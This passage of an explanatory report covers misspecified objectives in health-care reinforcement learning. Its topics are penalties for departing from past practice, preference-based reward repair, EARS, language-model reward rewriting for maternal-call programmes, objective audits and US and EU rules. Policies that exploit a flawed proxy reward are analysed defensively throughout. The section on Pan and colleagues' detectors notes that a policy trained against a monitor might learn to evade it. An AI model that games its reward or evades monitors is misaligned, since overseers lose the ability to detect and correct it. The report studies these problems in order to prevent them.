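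χ² = sum of (new share − reference share)² ÷ reference share

and the guarantee is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each score under that policy. A higher proxy score indicates a gain in true reward only if the increase outweighs a penalty for unfamiliarity, which is larger when the proxy is a poorer match for the true reward.

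Suppose r is 0.8, and past governments spent 10% of their days under tightened restrictions while few people were ill. A new policy doubles this to 20% and otherwise divides its time as before. χ² is then 0.11 and the charge is 0.2. If the proxy score rises by 0.3, the true reward must rise by at least (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.13. But if past governments spent only 1% of their days in that situation and the new policy spends 50%, χ² is about 24 and the charge is nearly 3. Even a proxy gain of 2 would then not guarantee any improvement, and the true reward could fall by as much as 1.2. If the new policy reaches situations that the reference policy never reached, the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee.

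Nobody can list every situation an epidemic might produce, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish days under the new policy from days under the reference policy. They use its output to estimate how unfamiliar each day is, and the new policy loses more points on days that look more unfamiliar.

Chatbot developers commonly use a different penalty, which compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation. This penalty works less well when decisions build on each other. If the reference policy tightens restrictions on one quiet day in 50 and the new policy on one in 25, their choices look similar on any given day. Over 50 quiet days, though, the chance of tightening at least once is 64% under the reference policy and 87% under the new one.

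The lockdown results fit this explanation. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

| Lockdown policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −29.57 |
| Reference policy (imitates hand-written rules and past government measures) | −12.26 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unfamiliar actions | −12.20 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty for unfamiliar situations | −10.68 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty for unfamiliar situations | −10.24 |
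| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |

KL divergence is another measure of the gap between two policies. If a policy spends 50 times as long in some situation as the reference policy did, the χ² penalty grows with that ratio, while the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm. The KL penalty has the best score in the table, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the χ² penalty. The difference between the two scores is within the variation between training runs.

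Most of the improvement over the proxy-trained policy comes from avoiding drastic actions, which an agency could also do by keeping the reference policy. With the best penalty, the trained policy scored about 2 points better than the reference policy, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 9.6 points better. This shortfall is hard to avoid, because penalising departures from past governments' practice discourages good departures as well as bad ones.

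The table also makes the penalties look a little better than they would be in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each one by looking at the true reward, which an agency couldn't do. Halving the strength of the KL penalty from 0.012 to 0.006 lowered the median score from −10.60 to −58.08, far worse than using no penalty. The χ² penalty was less sensitive to the choice of strength. In theory, its ideal strength is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so an agency that knew nothing about r could use the full standard deviation to be safe. In the lockdown task, that scored −10.73, almost as good as the best setting.

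This method therefore seems a sensible default where past practice was acceptable, but it can't help people whom past practice neglected. A care-management programme that stayed close to its old selections would keep passing over the same patients. The guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that the new policy be no worse than the old one under the true reward, which nobody has written down.

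### Repairing the formula

Recovering more of the loss requires information about what the proxy got wrong. In their 2025 paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues get it by asking which of two outcomes is better. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the formula that people wrote and learns a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that takes as input the situation, the action and what happens next. It could therefore learn to subtract points when the government tightens restrictions while hardly anyone is ill.

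Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Simulate epidemics under that policy and under a reference policy.
3. Ask a labeller to compare pairs of epidemics, one from each policy.
4. Refit g to all the answers so far, then start again.

Comparing the trained policy against a reference policy is a good way to find mistakes in the reward, because training steers the policy towards whatever the current reward scores highest. If the reward overvalues early tightening, epidemics with early tightening will appear in the comparisons and be judged worse.

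The answers usually don't determine g. Suppose the proxy scores an epidemic with early tightening at −3 and one from the reference policy at −5, but the labeller prefers the reference policy's. The correction has to close a gap of 2, which it can do by lowering the first score or raising the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues settle this with a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

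loss = misfit to the labels + λ₁ × (size of g where the proxy ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (size of g on the preferred epidemic where it ranked the pair wrongly)

Size here means the average square of the total correction to an epidemic, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that shrink as the proxy's correct rankings accumulate. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The λ₂ term penalises raising the score of the preferred epidemic, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the rejected one.

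A toy task in which a robot waters tomatoes shows why the two extra terms help. Without them, the repaired reward was too high for whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied that policy and ignored the remaining plants. In the lockdown task, removing the λ₁ term hurt performance most.

With the full loss, the lockdown policies overtook the reference policy. After two rounds of comparisons, they also had a higher true reward than the policies from every rival method tested, including learning a reward from scratch and using the penalty described above to stay close to past practice. The rivals' results in the lockdown task rose and fell as more labels came in, which would be a serious problem for an agency that couldn't see the true reward and wouldn't know when to stop. Training longer on the repaired reward further improved the lockdown policy but eventually made the insulin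 policy worse.

The lockdown task suits this method unusually well because the missing term only subtracts from the reward, and the loss favours deductions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a lockdown proxy that they call pessimistic, which cuts the penalty for critical illness to a twentieth of its true size. Repair worked there too, but shrinking a penalty raises the reward, so by their own definition this proxy was still optimistic. The insulin task is a better check because its cost proxy deducts points for insulin that the patient needs, and repair beat the rival methods there too.

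Once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the labels contain no errors and cover every pair of epidemics the two policies could produce. Repair can also stop too soon. When the trained policy wins all its comparisons with the reference policy, the labels don't lead to any further change in the correction, even if a much better policy exists.

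The method requires many labelled comparisons. In the lockdown task, each round simulated 79 epidemics under each of two policies and compared every history under one policy with every history under the other, which makes 6,241 comparisons of 192-day histories. At two minutes each, one round would take an official more than 200 hours. The study instead used a program to generate the labels from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many labels from human experts would have cost too much. An agency could probably manage with fewer, since putting 158 histories in order takes far fewer than 6,241 judgements, but nobody has shown that repair works as well with the number of labels a health department could afford.

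### Learning an objective without running the policy

Repairing an objective also requires somewhere to try out bad policies, and many health agencies have no simulator they trust. EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), from the 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, learns an objective in two stages from comparisons of imagined outcomes.

In the first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They suggest things people might care about, discard those the available data can't measure, and write a short program to compute each of the rest. For lockdowns, these measures might include the fraction of people critically ill and the strictness of restrictions. The model also guesses the range of possible totals for each measure over the whole period.

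In the second stage, EARS draws random totals from those ranges to create pairs of imagined outcomes, and the respondent chooses the better outcome in each pair. The two outcomes differ in at most two respects, to make them easier to compare. EARS looks for pairs where the weights that fit the answers so far differ most on which outcome is better.

Suppose the labeller follows the lockdown formula without political cost, in which a day at stage 4 counts as much as ten patient-days of critical illness in the town of 1,000. The labeller first chooses between 20 fewer patient-days and 50 fewer days at stage 4, and picks the fewer days at stage 4, so each of those days must be worth more than 0.4 patient-days. The labeller then chooses between 1,000 fewer patient-days and 50 fewer days at stage 4, and picks the fewer patient-days, so a day at stage 4 must be worth less than 20 patient-days. Each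 further question can narrow the range.

These outcomes don't have to happen or even be simulated, and some may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about epidemics that couldn't happen.

To judge the results, they use the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. They take 500 simulated epidemics, rank them by the learned reward and by the true reward, and calculate

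coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a score of 0.94 means 97% of pairs are in the right order.

With 2,000 noisy labels from the true reward, EARS scored 0.94 on the lockdown objective without political cost and 0.73 on the one with it. It needed no more labels than methods that learned from real simulator runs, and often fewer. Reward functions written directly by a language model never scored above 0.4 on the objective with political cost, even when the model had a detailed description of the formula.

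The true reward in that experiment can't score an imagined epidemic because its formula works day by day, so the researchers fitted a stand-in labeller to the true reward's ranking of 500 real simulator runs. They later used the same runs for the test, so the scores of 0.73 and 0.94 may be somewhat too high.

A second experiment avoids this problem and is closer to how an agency might use EARS. A language model did the labelling after reading a description of what the stakeholder wanted. Without political cost, EARS scored 0.74 with a description like one a careful official might write, compared with 0.68 for asking the model to write the reward directly. With a more technical description, the scores were 0.71 and 0.58. These leads are small given only three repetitions.

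With political cost included, EARS scored 0.32 when the labelling model had the technical description, meaning it ordered about two-thirds of pairs correctly. Its score was below 0.5 with either description. Both descriptions explicitly mentioned the political cost, and the more realistic one included a warning against tightening restrictions while infections were low.

The realistic description may explain part of the language model's low score. It makes keeping critical cases low the primary goal, whereas the formula penalises one early step up as much as hundreds of patient-days of critical illness. An official who followed the description faithfully would often disagree with the formula. But the score was still low with the technical description, which gave the relative weights in numbers. Stating an omitted concern in words doesn't seem to be enough to give it the right weight in the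 objective.

The coefficient also does not show how a policy trained on EARS's rewards would behave, because nobody trained one. The 500 epidemics came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. A policy trained on the learned reward might lead to epidemics unlike any of these, where that reward could be badly wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped this step because training policies takes a lot of resources, and they argue that their measure tests the reward more directly because it compares whole rankings. It does, but an agency would still need to see how the trained policy behaves before using it.

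EARS is also limited by its list of considerations. If the opening conversation doesn't produce a measure of tightening without visible need, changing the weights can't add one. The clinic in the earlier example could answer thousands of questions about admissions and vaccinations without anyone learning that it neglects shift workers.

### Giving instructions in plain language

A health worker who knows exactly what is wrong with a call list may not want to compare thousands of pairs of options to fix it. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the user type an instruction, and a language model rewrites the reward function to match.

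The system was designed around ARMMAN's calls to mothers in India, which are treated as a *restless bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", a gambler chooses which of several machines to play. Ordinarily a machine changes only when someone plays it, but in the restless version the machines also change when nobody is playing them. Here each mother is a machine, and she may start or stop listening to the automated messages whether or not a health worker calls her.

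SAHELI's reward counts every mother's listening equally. The Decision-Language Model can make the reward depend on facts such as age, education and income. For example, if only next week matters, a call might raise one mother's chance of listening from 0.3 to 0.5 and another's from 0.4 to 0.5. With equal rewards, the calls are worth 0.2 and 0.1, so the first mother gets the call. If someone asked the system to favour mothers who left school early, which describes only the second mother, and the new reward gave her listening three times the weight, her call would be worth 0.3 and she would get it instead.

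The user's instruction is the only human input. The language model also receives a list of the recorded facts about each mother and notes on how to write the code. It then proposes several reward functions. The system trains a calling policy on each one in simulation and tallies how much of the listening came from each group. The language model reads these tallies, picks the reward function that best fits the instruction, and uses it as an example in the next round.

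Behari and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini Pro on a simulation built from anonymised ARMMAN records, not on real calls, and describe the results as close to what a human designer achieves. The field evidence comes from earlier systems with a fixed reward, which Behari and colleagues credit with cutting drops in engagement by about 30%. That evidence shows that restless bandits can choose useful calls, but not that a language model can safely change what the calls are for.

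The main danger is to mothers whom the instruction doesn't mention, because the number of calls is fixed and extra calls for one group leave fewer for everyone else. The user may accept this in principle without knowing who will get fewer calls. For example, if most of the mothers who left school early live in one district, following the instruction may take calls away from another district, even if the user never mentioned districts.

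The tallies could hide some of this damage because they show each group's share of all listening. Suppose the instruction is to favour young mothers and there are two candidate reward functions.

| | Weeks of listening, young mothers | Weeks of listening, other mothers | Young mothers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 350 | 670 | 34% |
| Candidate B | 340 | 500 | 40% |

Candidate B follows the instruction better when judged by shares, but both groups listen less under it, including the young mothers it is supposed to help. These figures are invented, and a well-trained policy might rarely produce such a bad candidate, but adding the totals to the tallies would be an easy precaution. The published test might also miss the problem, because it judges each policy by a formula that corresponds to the instruction.

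*Balancing Act* (2024) proposes a remedy called the Social Choice Language Model. A language model still writes the candidate reward functions, but a separate component chooses among them using a social welfare function the user selects. Suppose young mothers and other mothers are equally numerous, and three candidates lead to these listening rates.

| Candidate | Young mothers | Other mothers | Average | Lower of the two |
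|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| D | 45% | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |
| E | 38% | 36% | 37% | 36% |

Following the instruction alone would select C, maximising the average selects D, and maximising the rate of the worse-off group selects E. The user still has to choose between these rules, and there is no more agreement about them than about inequality weights for QALYs. But the choice is now a setting that a manager can read and a mother's representative can dispute, which is clearly better than leaving it to a language model's interpretation of one sentence. The setting can protect only the groups that someone has included in the comparison.

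### Would people notice what is missing?

People who give feedback make mistakes, as the shifting answers to kidney dilemmas showed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested repair with noisier labels in the tomato task, but not for lockdowns. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but performance fell when the noise was enough to lower labellers' accuracy on a comparison from 90% to 75%.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) addresses the same problem for language models that write reward functions for ARMMAN. Ordinary training treats each recorded preference as correct. The robust version allows for the possibility that some are wrong and trains against the worst case within a limited range, which reduces the influence of any one doubtful label.

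This helps with errors that differ from one label to the next, but not when all the labellers overlook the same thing, because their answers will then agree and look reliable.

In the lockdown experiments, no person had to notice that the objective left out political cost. The labels for reward repair came from the true reward, which already included it. The labels for EARS came either from that formula or from a language model whose description named the problem. The experiments show that the methods can pass a concern from the labels into the objective, but they provide no evidence that officials or citizens would express that concern in their labels.

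The simulated labeller was also implausibly sharp. In repair, the chance that it prefers one epidemic to another depends on the difference d between their true rewards:

chance of preferring the better one = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

The early move to stage 1 in the earlier example lowered the true reward by 6.27 points overall. If two 192-day histories differed only in that move and its effects, the labeller would reject the one with early tightening 99.8% of the time (ignoring the slight discount on later days). A real official might not notice the difference, since stage 1 closes nothing and the history with early tightening shows fewer people in hospital.

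If labellers cared only about illness and restrictions, their answers would mostly match the proxy's ranking. The loss would then treat the proxy's ranking of those pairs as correct, and the λ₁ term would hold the correction near zero, so the agency would conclude that its objective needed no repair.

Comparing complete histories may even make this outcome more likely. A labeller who views two histories side by side sees the epidemic that early measures prevented, which the public never sees, and may well choose the early measures for that reason.

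Researchers could test this without waiting for another pandemic by showing officials and residents a simulated epidemic one day at a time, using only the figures the public would have had, and asking at each change of stage whether they would accept it. The researchers shouldn't mention political consequences beforehand. If the repaired reward then penalised early tightening, the missing term would have come from participants' answers without prompting. Participants might also disagree, with epidemiologists accepting measures that shopkeepers reject, and the researchers would then have to decide whose answers to use before fitting one correction for everyone.

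## Auditing an objective

People don't fix an objective they believe is sound. An audit can test whether they are right, but what it finds depends on what the auditor can see. Staff at a health agency can usually read the objective of a system they built themselves. A hospital that buys a system may see only its decisions, and outside researchers may have only records of what happened to patients afterwards. Regulators can sometimes demand more information.

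### Comparing the aim with the score

An auditor who can read the objective can start by comparing what the system is for with the quantity it scores. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) bases a procedure for health organisations on this comparison. It calls what a system should predict its *ideal target* and what it does predict its *actual target*.

The auditor first lists the organisation's algorithms, including any simple score that someone works out by hand. Staff often don't think of a risk score as an algorithm, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest searching the health records for words such as "score", "index" and "risk". The auditor then asks what each algorithm predicts, which can take persistence. In the Playbook's main example, the head of the team using a tool replies that it predicts risk, and the auditor learns only from the developer's promotional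 material that it predicts each patient's medical spending over the next year.

The Playbook lists six mismatches that the team found in its work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies. This table shows four of them.

| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage score | A condition that needs immediate care | A nurse's rating, and the resources the patient will probably use |
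| Forecast of missed appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment |
| Mobility score for planning discharge | Being unable to live at home without help | Physical movement and daily activities |
| Forecast of new disease | Falling ill | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer |

The forecast of missed appointments does not distinguish a patient whose bus didn't come from one who decided not to go. The mobility score is the same for two patients who move equally well, even if only one can afford help at home.

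Obermeyer and colleagues report that, in their work, systems with the wrong target were far more common than systems that aimed at the right target and missed. Their experience is useful, but it isn't a survey, since they were looking for wrong targets and organisations that invite auditors may differ from those that don't.

The comparison is good at finding a wrong measure or a scope that is too narrow. It would have quickly revealed the problem with the five-year limit in the UK's liver score, since the scheme's stated aim was to gain years of life. It doesn't find wrong weights, because an objective can include all the right things and still weight them badly. It also can't find a concern that is missing from both the stated aim and the objective. If a health ministry wrote that its lockdown policy was meant to protect health and the economy, the objective without political cost would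 match that aim perfectly.

### Asking whether a prediction should decide

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, question more than the target. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to decide what happens to that person. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of them closely, including ImpactPro, a medical risk tool sold by the company Optum. They make seven objections to such systems:

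- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A school may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if the student's family is moving to another city, extra support won't change that.
- The actual target may differ from the ideal one.
- The people in the training data may differ from the people the system is used on.
- Some events, such as a crime committed on the spur of the moment, are hard for anyone to predict.
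- The system may make more mistakes about one group than another. When two groups have different underlying rates of the outcome, a well-calibrated score can't also give them equal rates of false alarms.
- People can't effectively challenge a decision without an explanation and a way to appeal, and providing both uses up much of the time that automation was meant to save.
- People adapt to the score. A proposed American formula would have allocated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher, which gave people with kidney disease a reason not to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

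Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight systems, but they also counted evidence from similar systems and their own analysis, which makes the finding less decisive. For ImpactPro, they had direct evidence for two objections and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other five.

They turn the objections into 27 questions and want developers to answer them before using such a system. They say that outsiders currently have to prove that a system does harm, and would instead presume it illegitimate until the developer has justified it.

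The questions can expose omissions that a comparison of targets would miss. For example, asking how a patient could contest a liver score would have revealed that doctors couldn't override it. But the presumption seems too strong for some health systems. SAHELI fits the definition, but it avoids the first objection by estimating what a call would change, and it did well in field trials. Wang and colleagues accept that a system needs less justification when the stakes are low or when it hands out opportunities rather than burdens.

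Their definition also excludes hand-written formulas and decisions about whole populations, so it does not cover the lung formula, Stanford's vaccine ranking or lockdown policies. An auditor could still usefully ask most of the same questions about them.

### Recording the choices

Objectives can change, as the lung formula's weights did, so an audit may go out of date. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers update whenever they change what a system optimises. They would record why they chose the objective, what they expect it to do, and what evidence would show that they were wrong.

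Developers already publish *model cards*, which describe how a model was built and tested. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would not be enough, because the effects of a system change as people respond to it and as its owners retrain it. Model cards also don't explain why the designers chose one approach over another.

An entry for the lung formula could give the board's reason for raising the weight on placement efficiency, along with how many fewer organs the board expected to go to people out of order, and by when. A patient group that opposed the change could then hold the board to that prediction.

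Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic simulator, none of which is a health system. The examples show how to fill in a report but not whether doing so leads anyone to correct an objective. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expresses the hope that regulators will eventually require the reports as part of certifying a system.

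Zhao proposes a similar record, called an evidence card, for reinforcement learning in health care. It would list every part of the reward, every constraint and the people who chose them. If the reward uses a stand-in for patients' health, researchers would give evidence that the two are linked. For SAHELI, that evidence would include the interviews about calcium and iron. Researchers would also describe the policies they rejected and the conditions under which the chosen policy would become unacceptable.

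Both kinds of record depend on what their writers think to include. They can still help an outsider, because a list of everything the objective counts makes it easier to notice what is missing.

### Changing the reward to see whether the policy changes

An auditor who can retrain the policy can also vary the reward, as Zhao recommends researchers do. As a small example, suppose that tightening early in the simulated town, by moving to stage 1 while one person in 1,000 is infected, would mean four fewer critical patients on each of the next 20 days, twice the benefit assumed earlier. Each row of the table starts with the objective that leaves out political cost and makes one change to it.

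| Change to the objective | Points for tightening | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.53 | Tighten |
| Halve the weight on critical illness | +0.13 | Tighten |
| Double the penalty for each day at stage 1 | +0.28 | Tighten |
| Add political cost | −5.87 | Wait |

An auditor who varied only the existing weights would get the same decision every time and might conclude that the objective was sound. This test can show which weights matter too much to be guessed, but it can't show that a missing term matters until somebody suggests adding it.

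A parent might complain that the objective ignores lost schooling, or a shopkeeper that it ignores closures just before Christmas. Once someone raises such a concern, an auditor can test whether the omission matters by adding the concern to the objective with a rough weight and retraining the policy. If the policy stays the same for every weight that anyone would defend, the omission does no harm for now. If the policy changes, the agency has to decide how much the concern should count. The auditor can run a quicker check with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares how two versions of an objective rank the same simulated epidemics and requires no training.

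### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

The methods so far require access to the objective. Pan and colleagues looked for a way to spot bad policies from their behaviour alone. They assumed that the auditor has a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. Their trusted policy for lockdowns was a fairly small neural network.

Their detectors run the policy under suspicion through 32 simulated epidemics. Each day, the policy gives a probability to each of its three options (tighten, relax or keep the present restrictions). The detector works out what probabilities the trusted policy would have given in the same situation and measures the gap. One of the two measures they used, the Hellinger distance, is

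distance = ½ × sum of (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for the same option. It is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same option. If the trusted policy would keep restrictions with a probability of 90% and tighten them with a probability of 10%, and the other policy has these the other way round, the distance is 0.4.

Each detector then combines the daily distances into one suspicion score. Two take the average, one using the Hellinger distance and the other a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The third takes the range, which is the largest Hellinger distance minus the smallest.

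Pan and colleagues judged the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing averages 50%. For lockdowns there were six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so the published percentages can be converted back into counts of correctly ranked pairs.

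| Detector | AUROC | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence | 45.2% | 19 of 42 |
| Average Hellinger distance | 59.5% | 25 of 42 |
| Range of Hellinger distance | 88.1% | 37 of 42 |

There are so few policies that one unusual problematic policy could move the AUROC by almost 17 percentage points, because each appears in seven of the pairs. A detector that scored policies at random would get 37 or more pairs right only about 1% of the time, so the best result is probably not pure luck. But it is the best of three attempts, and the team member who labelled the policies left out any that seemed ambiguous, which made the detectors' task easier than an agency's would be.

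The same detectors performed quite differently on Pan and colleagues' four traffic tasks. The two averages had done badly on lockdowns but reached 88.9% on one of the traffic tasks. The range fell to 57.1% on a task whose proxy measured speed only near a motorway merge. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

One likely reason is that policies can go wrong in different patterns. Suppose one lockdown policy differs from the trusted policy by 0.05 on each of 200 days, while another differs by 0.4 on ten days and agrees on the rest. The first has the higher average difference (0.05 against 0.02), and the second has the higher range (0.4 against 0). If the second policy tightens restrictions on those ten days before anyone is visibly ill, the problem would show up in the range but not in the average. The range would miss a policy that is slightly wrong every day. An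 agency can't tell which detector suits its system without examples of bad policies, and to label those it would already need something like the true reward.

An agency would also need to know what score should cause concern. Another of the published measures implies that the range detector, with the best possible cut-off, would catch all six problematic lockdown policies and wrongly flag one acceptable one. But Pan and colleagues used the labels to find that cut-off. An agency with a single policy and no labels would have a suspicion score and nothing to compare it with.

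An advantage of this method is that the auditor doesn't have to guess what the objective left out, because a strange pattern of decisions is enough to start an inquiry. But the method has the same limits as training a policy to stay close to past practice. It treats good departures from the trusted policy like bad ones, and it can't find an omission that the trusted policy shares.

Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors during training to discourage bad behaviour. They warn that a policy might then learn to avoid detection, so the detector would have to stay reliable even when the policy is optimised against it. An agency would be wise to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for audits.

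### Comparing what happens to people

An auditor with records of patients' health can judge a system without seeing how it works. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021), Ziad Obermeyer compares this to regulating a toaster oven. An inspector can check that the oven does its job without opening it.

The Playbook gives a simple version of this check. The auditor sorts patients into bands by score, then compares the average health needs of different groups within each band. This comparison revealed the bias reported in the care-management study.

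The care-management algorithm predicted spending well for both groups, so the comparison must use the ideal target instead. Obermeyer and colleagues say that no basic automated check can reveal a wrong target, because every such check measures the algorithm against the target it was given.

No single measure of health need is perfect either, so they recommend using several. Even blood pressure readings are missing for people who never see a doctor. One of their partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. It trained its model only on people with test results, because treating everyone else as healthy would have excluded patients who had trouble getting tested. It then applied the model to everyone and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people at highest risk. In early results, the model mostly identified patients of colour and people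 from poorer neighbourhoods.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. In an emergency department, quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, but missing a heart attack can be fatal. To audit a triage score, Obermeyer and colleagues therefore asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then checked how many cases the score caught in each group. It caught more in white patients than in Black patients.

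Comparisons by group reveal a problem only if the auditor chooses a group that the system treats badly. At the phone clinic, comparing Black and white households might show no difference, while families who work shifts never get a call. The auditor can't solve this by testing every possible group. If the clinic records 20 yes-or-no facts about each of its 5,000 households, those facts can combine in more than a million ways. Even testing the 20 facts separately at the usual 5% level would produce one false alarm on average. And if nobody has recorded who works shifts, no test on the records will directly reveal that those families are being missed.

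The same applies to outcomes. Somebody has to suspect that remote visits have fallen before they check the number. Some concerns, such as consent, may not appear in health records at all.

Auditors need people who can point out possible problems. Stanford's medical residents could have done this before the vaccines arrived if anyone had shown them the ranking. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that organisations give staff a safe way to report concerns and include patients on the committee that oversees algorithms. That seems at least as important as the statistics, because the people a system neglects often know things about their lives that aren't in any database.

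Auditors also have to repeat the comparison after a system goes live, because a single audit before launch can't detect how the system's decisions affect later records. Zhao points out that giving a group less help can reduce the benefit later records show for that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less.

### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools". *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait,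 and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The Section 1557 rule covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, but it applies only to clinical decisions. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* lists scheduling and staffing among the uses the rule excludes, so it probably wouldn't cover a forecast of missed appointments that a clinic used only for scheduling. It also wouldn't cover a lockdown policy, which isn't a decision about a patient's care.

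The rule requires hospitals to identify tools by their inputs, which is an odd choice given that the care-management algorithm was biased without using race. Obermeyer and colleagues advise auditors to look at the target before the inputs. A hospital might still have had to examine the algorithm if it used age or sex, as risk scores commonly do. But a hospital that followed the wording closely could check every input and never ask what the tool predicts. The rule requires hospitals to examine discrimination, but they would consider the objective only if someone recognised it as the cause.

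Most of the rule is still in force. A federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and the *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026), from the federal health department (HHS), confirms that the others remain. HHS said in June 2026 that it will go on enforcing the rule's protections on race, age and disability.

How firmly the department will do so is harder to say. Hospitals had to comply with the duties on decision tools by May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that the department had removed guidance from its website and was reorganising, which left its intentions unclear. McDermott notes that the department hasn't set how often hospitals must review their tools. The three duties also don't include publishing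 the results, so outsiders have little chance of finding out how many hospitals comply.

A more recent change could matter more for wrong targets. In 2026, HHS stopped using *disparate impact* to determine discrimination under Title VI, the main civil-rights law on race in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, which describes the care-management algorithm well. Section 1557 is a separate law but builds on Title VI, so it is uncertain whether a hospital would still break the 2024 rule by using a tool that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients.

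Auditors are also about to lose a source of documents. Another set of federal rules has required developers of certified health-record software to provide model cards for predictive tools and manage the tools' risks. The government published a rule in October 2026 that removes both requirements from 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). HHS estimates that the whole rule, which also removes other requirements, will save more than $1.5 billion (Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)).

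California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opposed the change, arguing in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* that hospitals would find it much harder to obey anti-discrimination law without the cards. His argument is good because a hospital remains responsible for tools it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. It can still demand the information when it negotiates a contract, though a small clinic has little bargaining power against a large supplier.

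Even when developers had to provide the cards, the requirement did not cover every tool. ONC, the federal office for health technology, defined predictive tools as those that learn relationships from training data, a definition that excludes a points formula like Stanford's. ONC also left developers to decide whether their own products met the definition.

### Europe and the NHS

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer to requiring scrutiny of the objective. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care and those that triage emergency patients. Developers of these systems must document what the system optimises for and why they made their main design choices. Public bodies that use the systems must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights.

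These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. They will require developers to record and explain an objective, but an inspector will still have to judge whether it is the right one. The list of high-risk uses also doesn't obviously include a system that recommends lockdowns.

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, designed an algorithmic impact assessment for England's health service to pilot with teams that wanted to build AI systems using a national collection of medical images. A team would describe its system's purpose and the harm it might do, then discuss both with patients and members of the public before a committee decided whether to release the images. The assessment would be a condition of getting the images, not a general legal duty.

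The discussion with patients is the most promising part, because it brings in suspicions the team might not have had. But it takes place before the team has the data, when there may be only a plan to examine. Someone would have to repeat it once the system had a finished objective, because a team can describe a good purpose and later train its model on whatever the records contain.

### When audits have changed something

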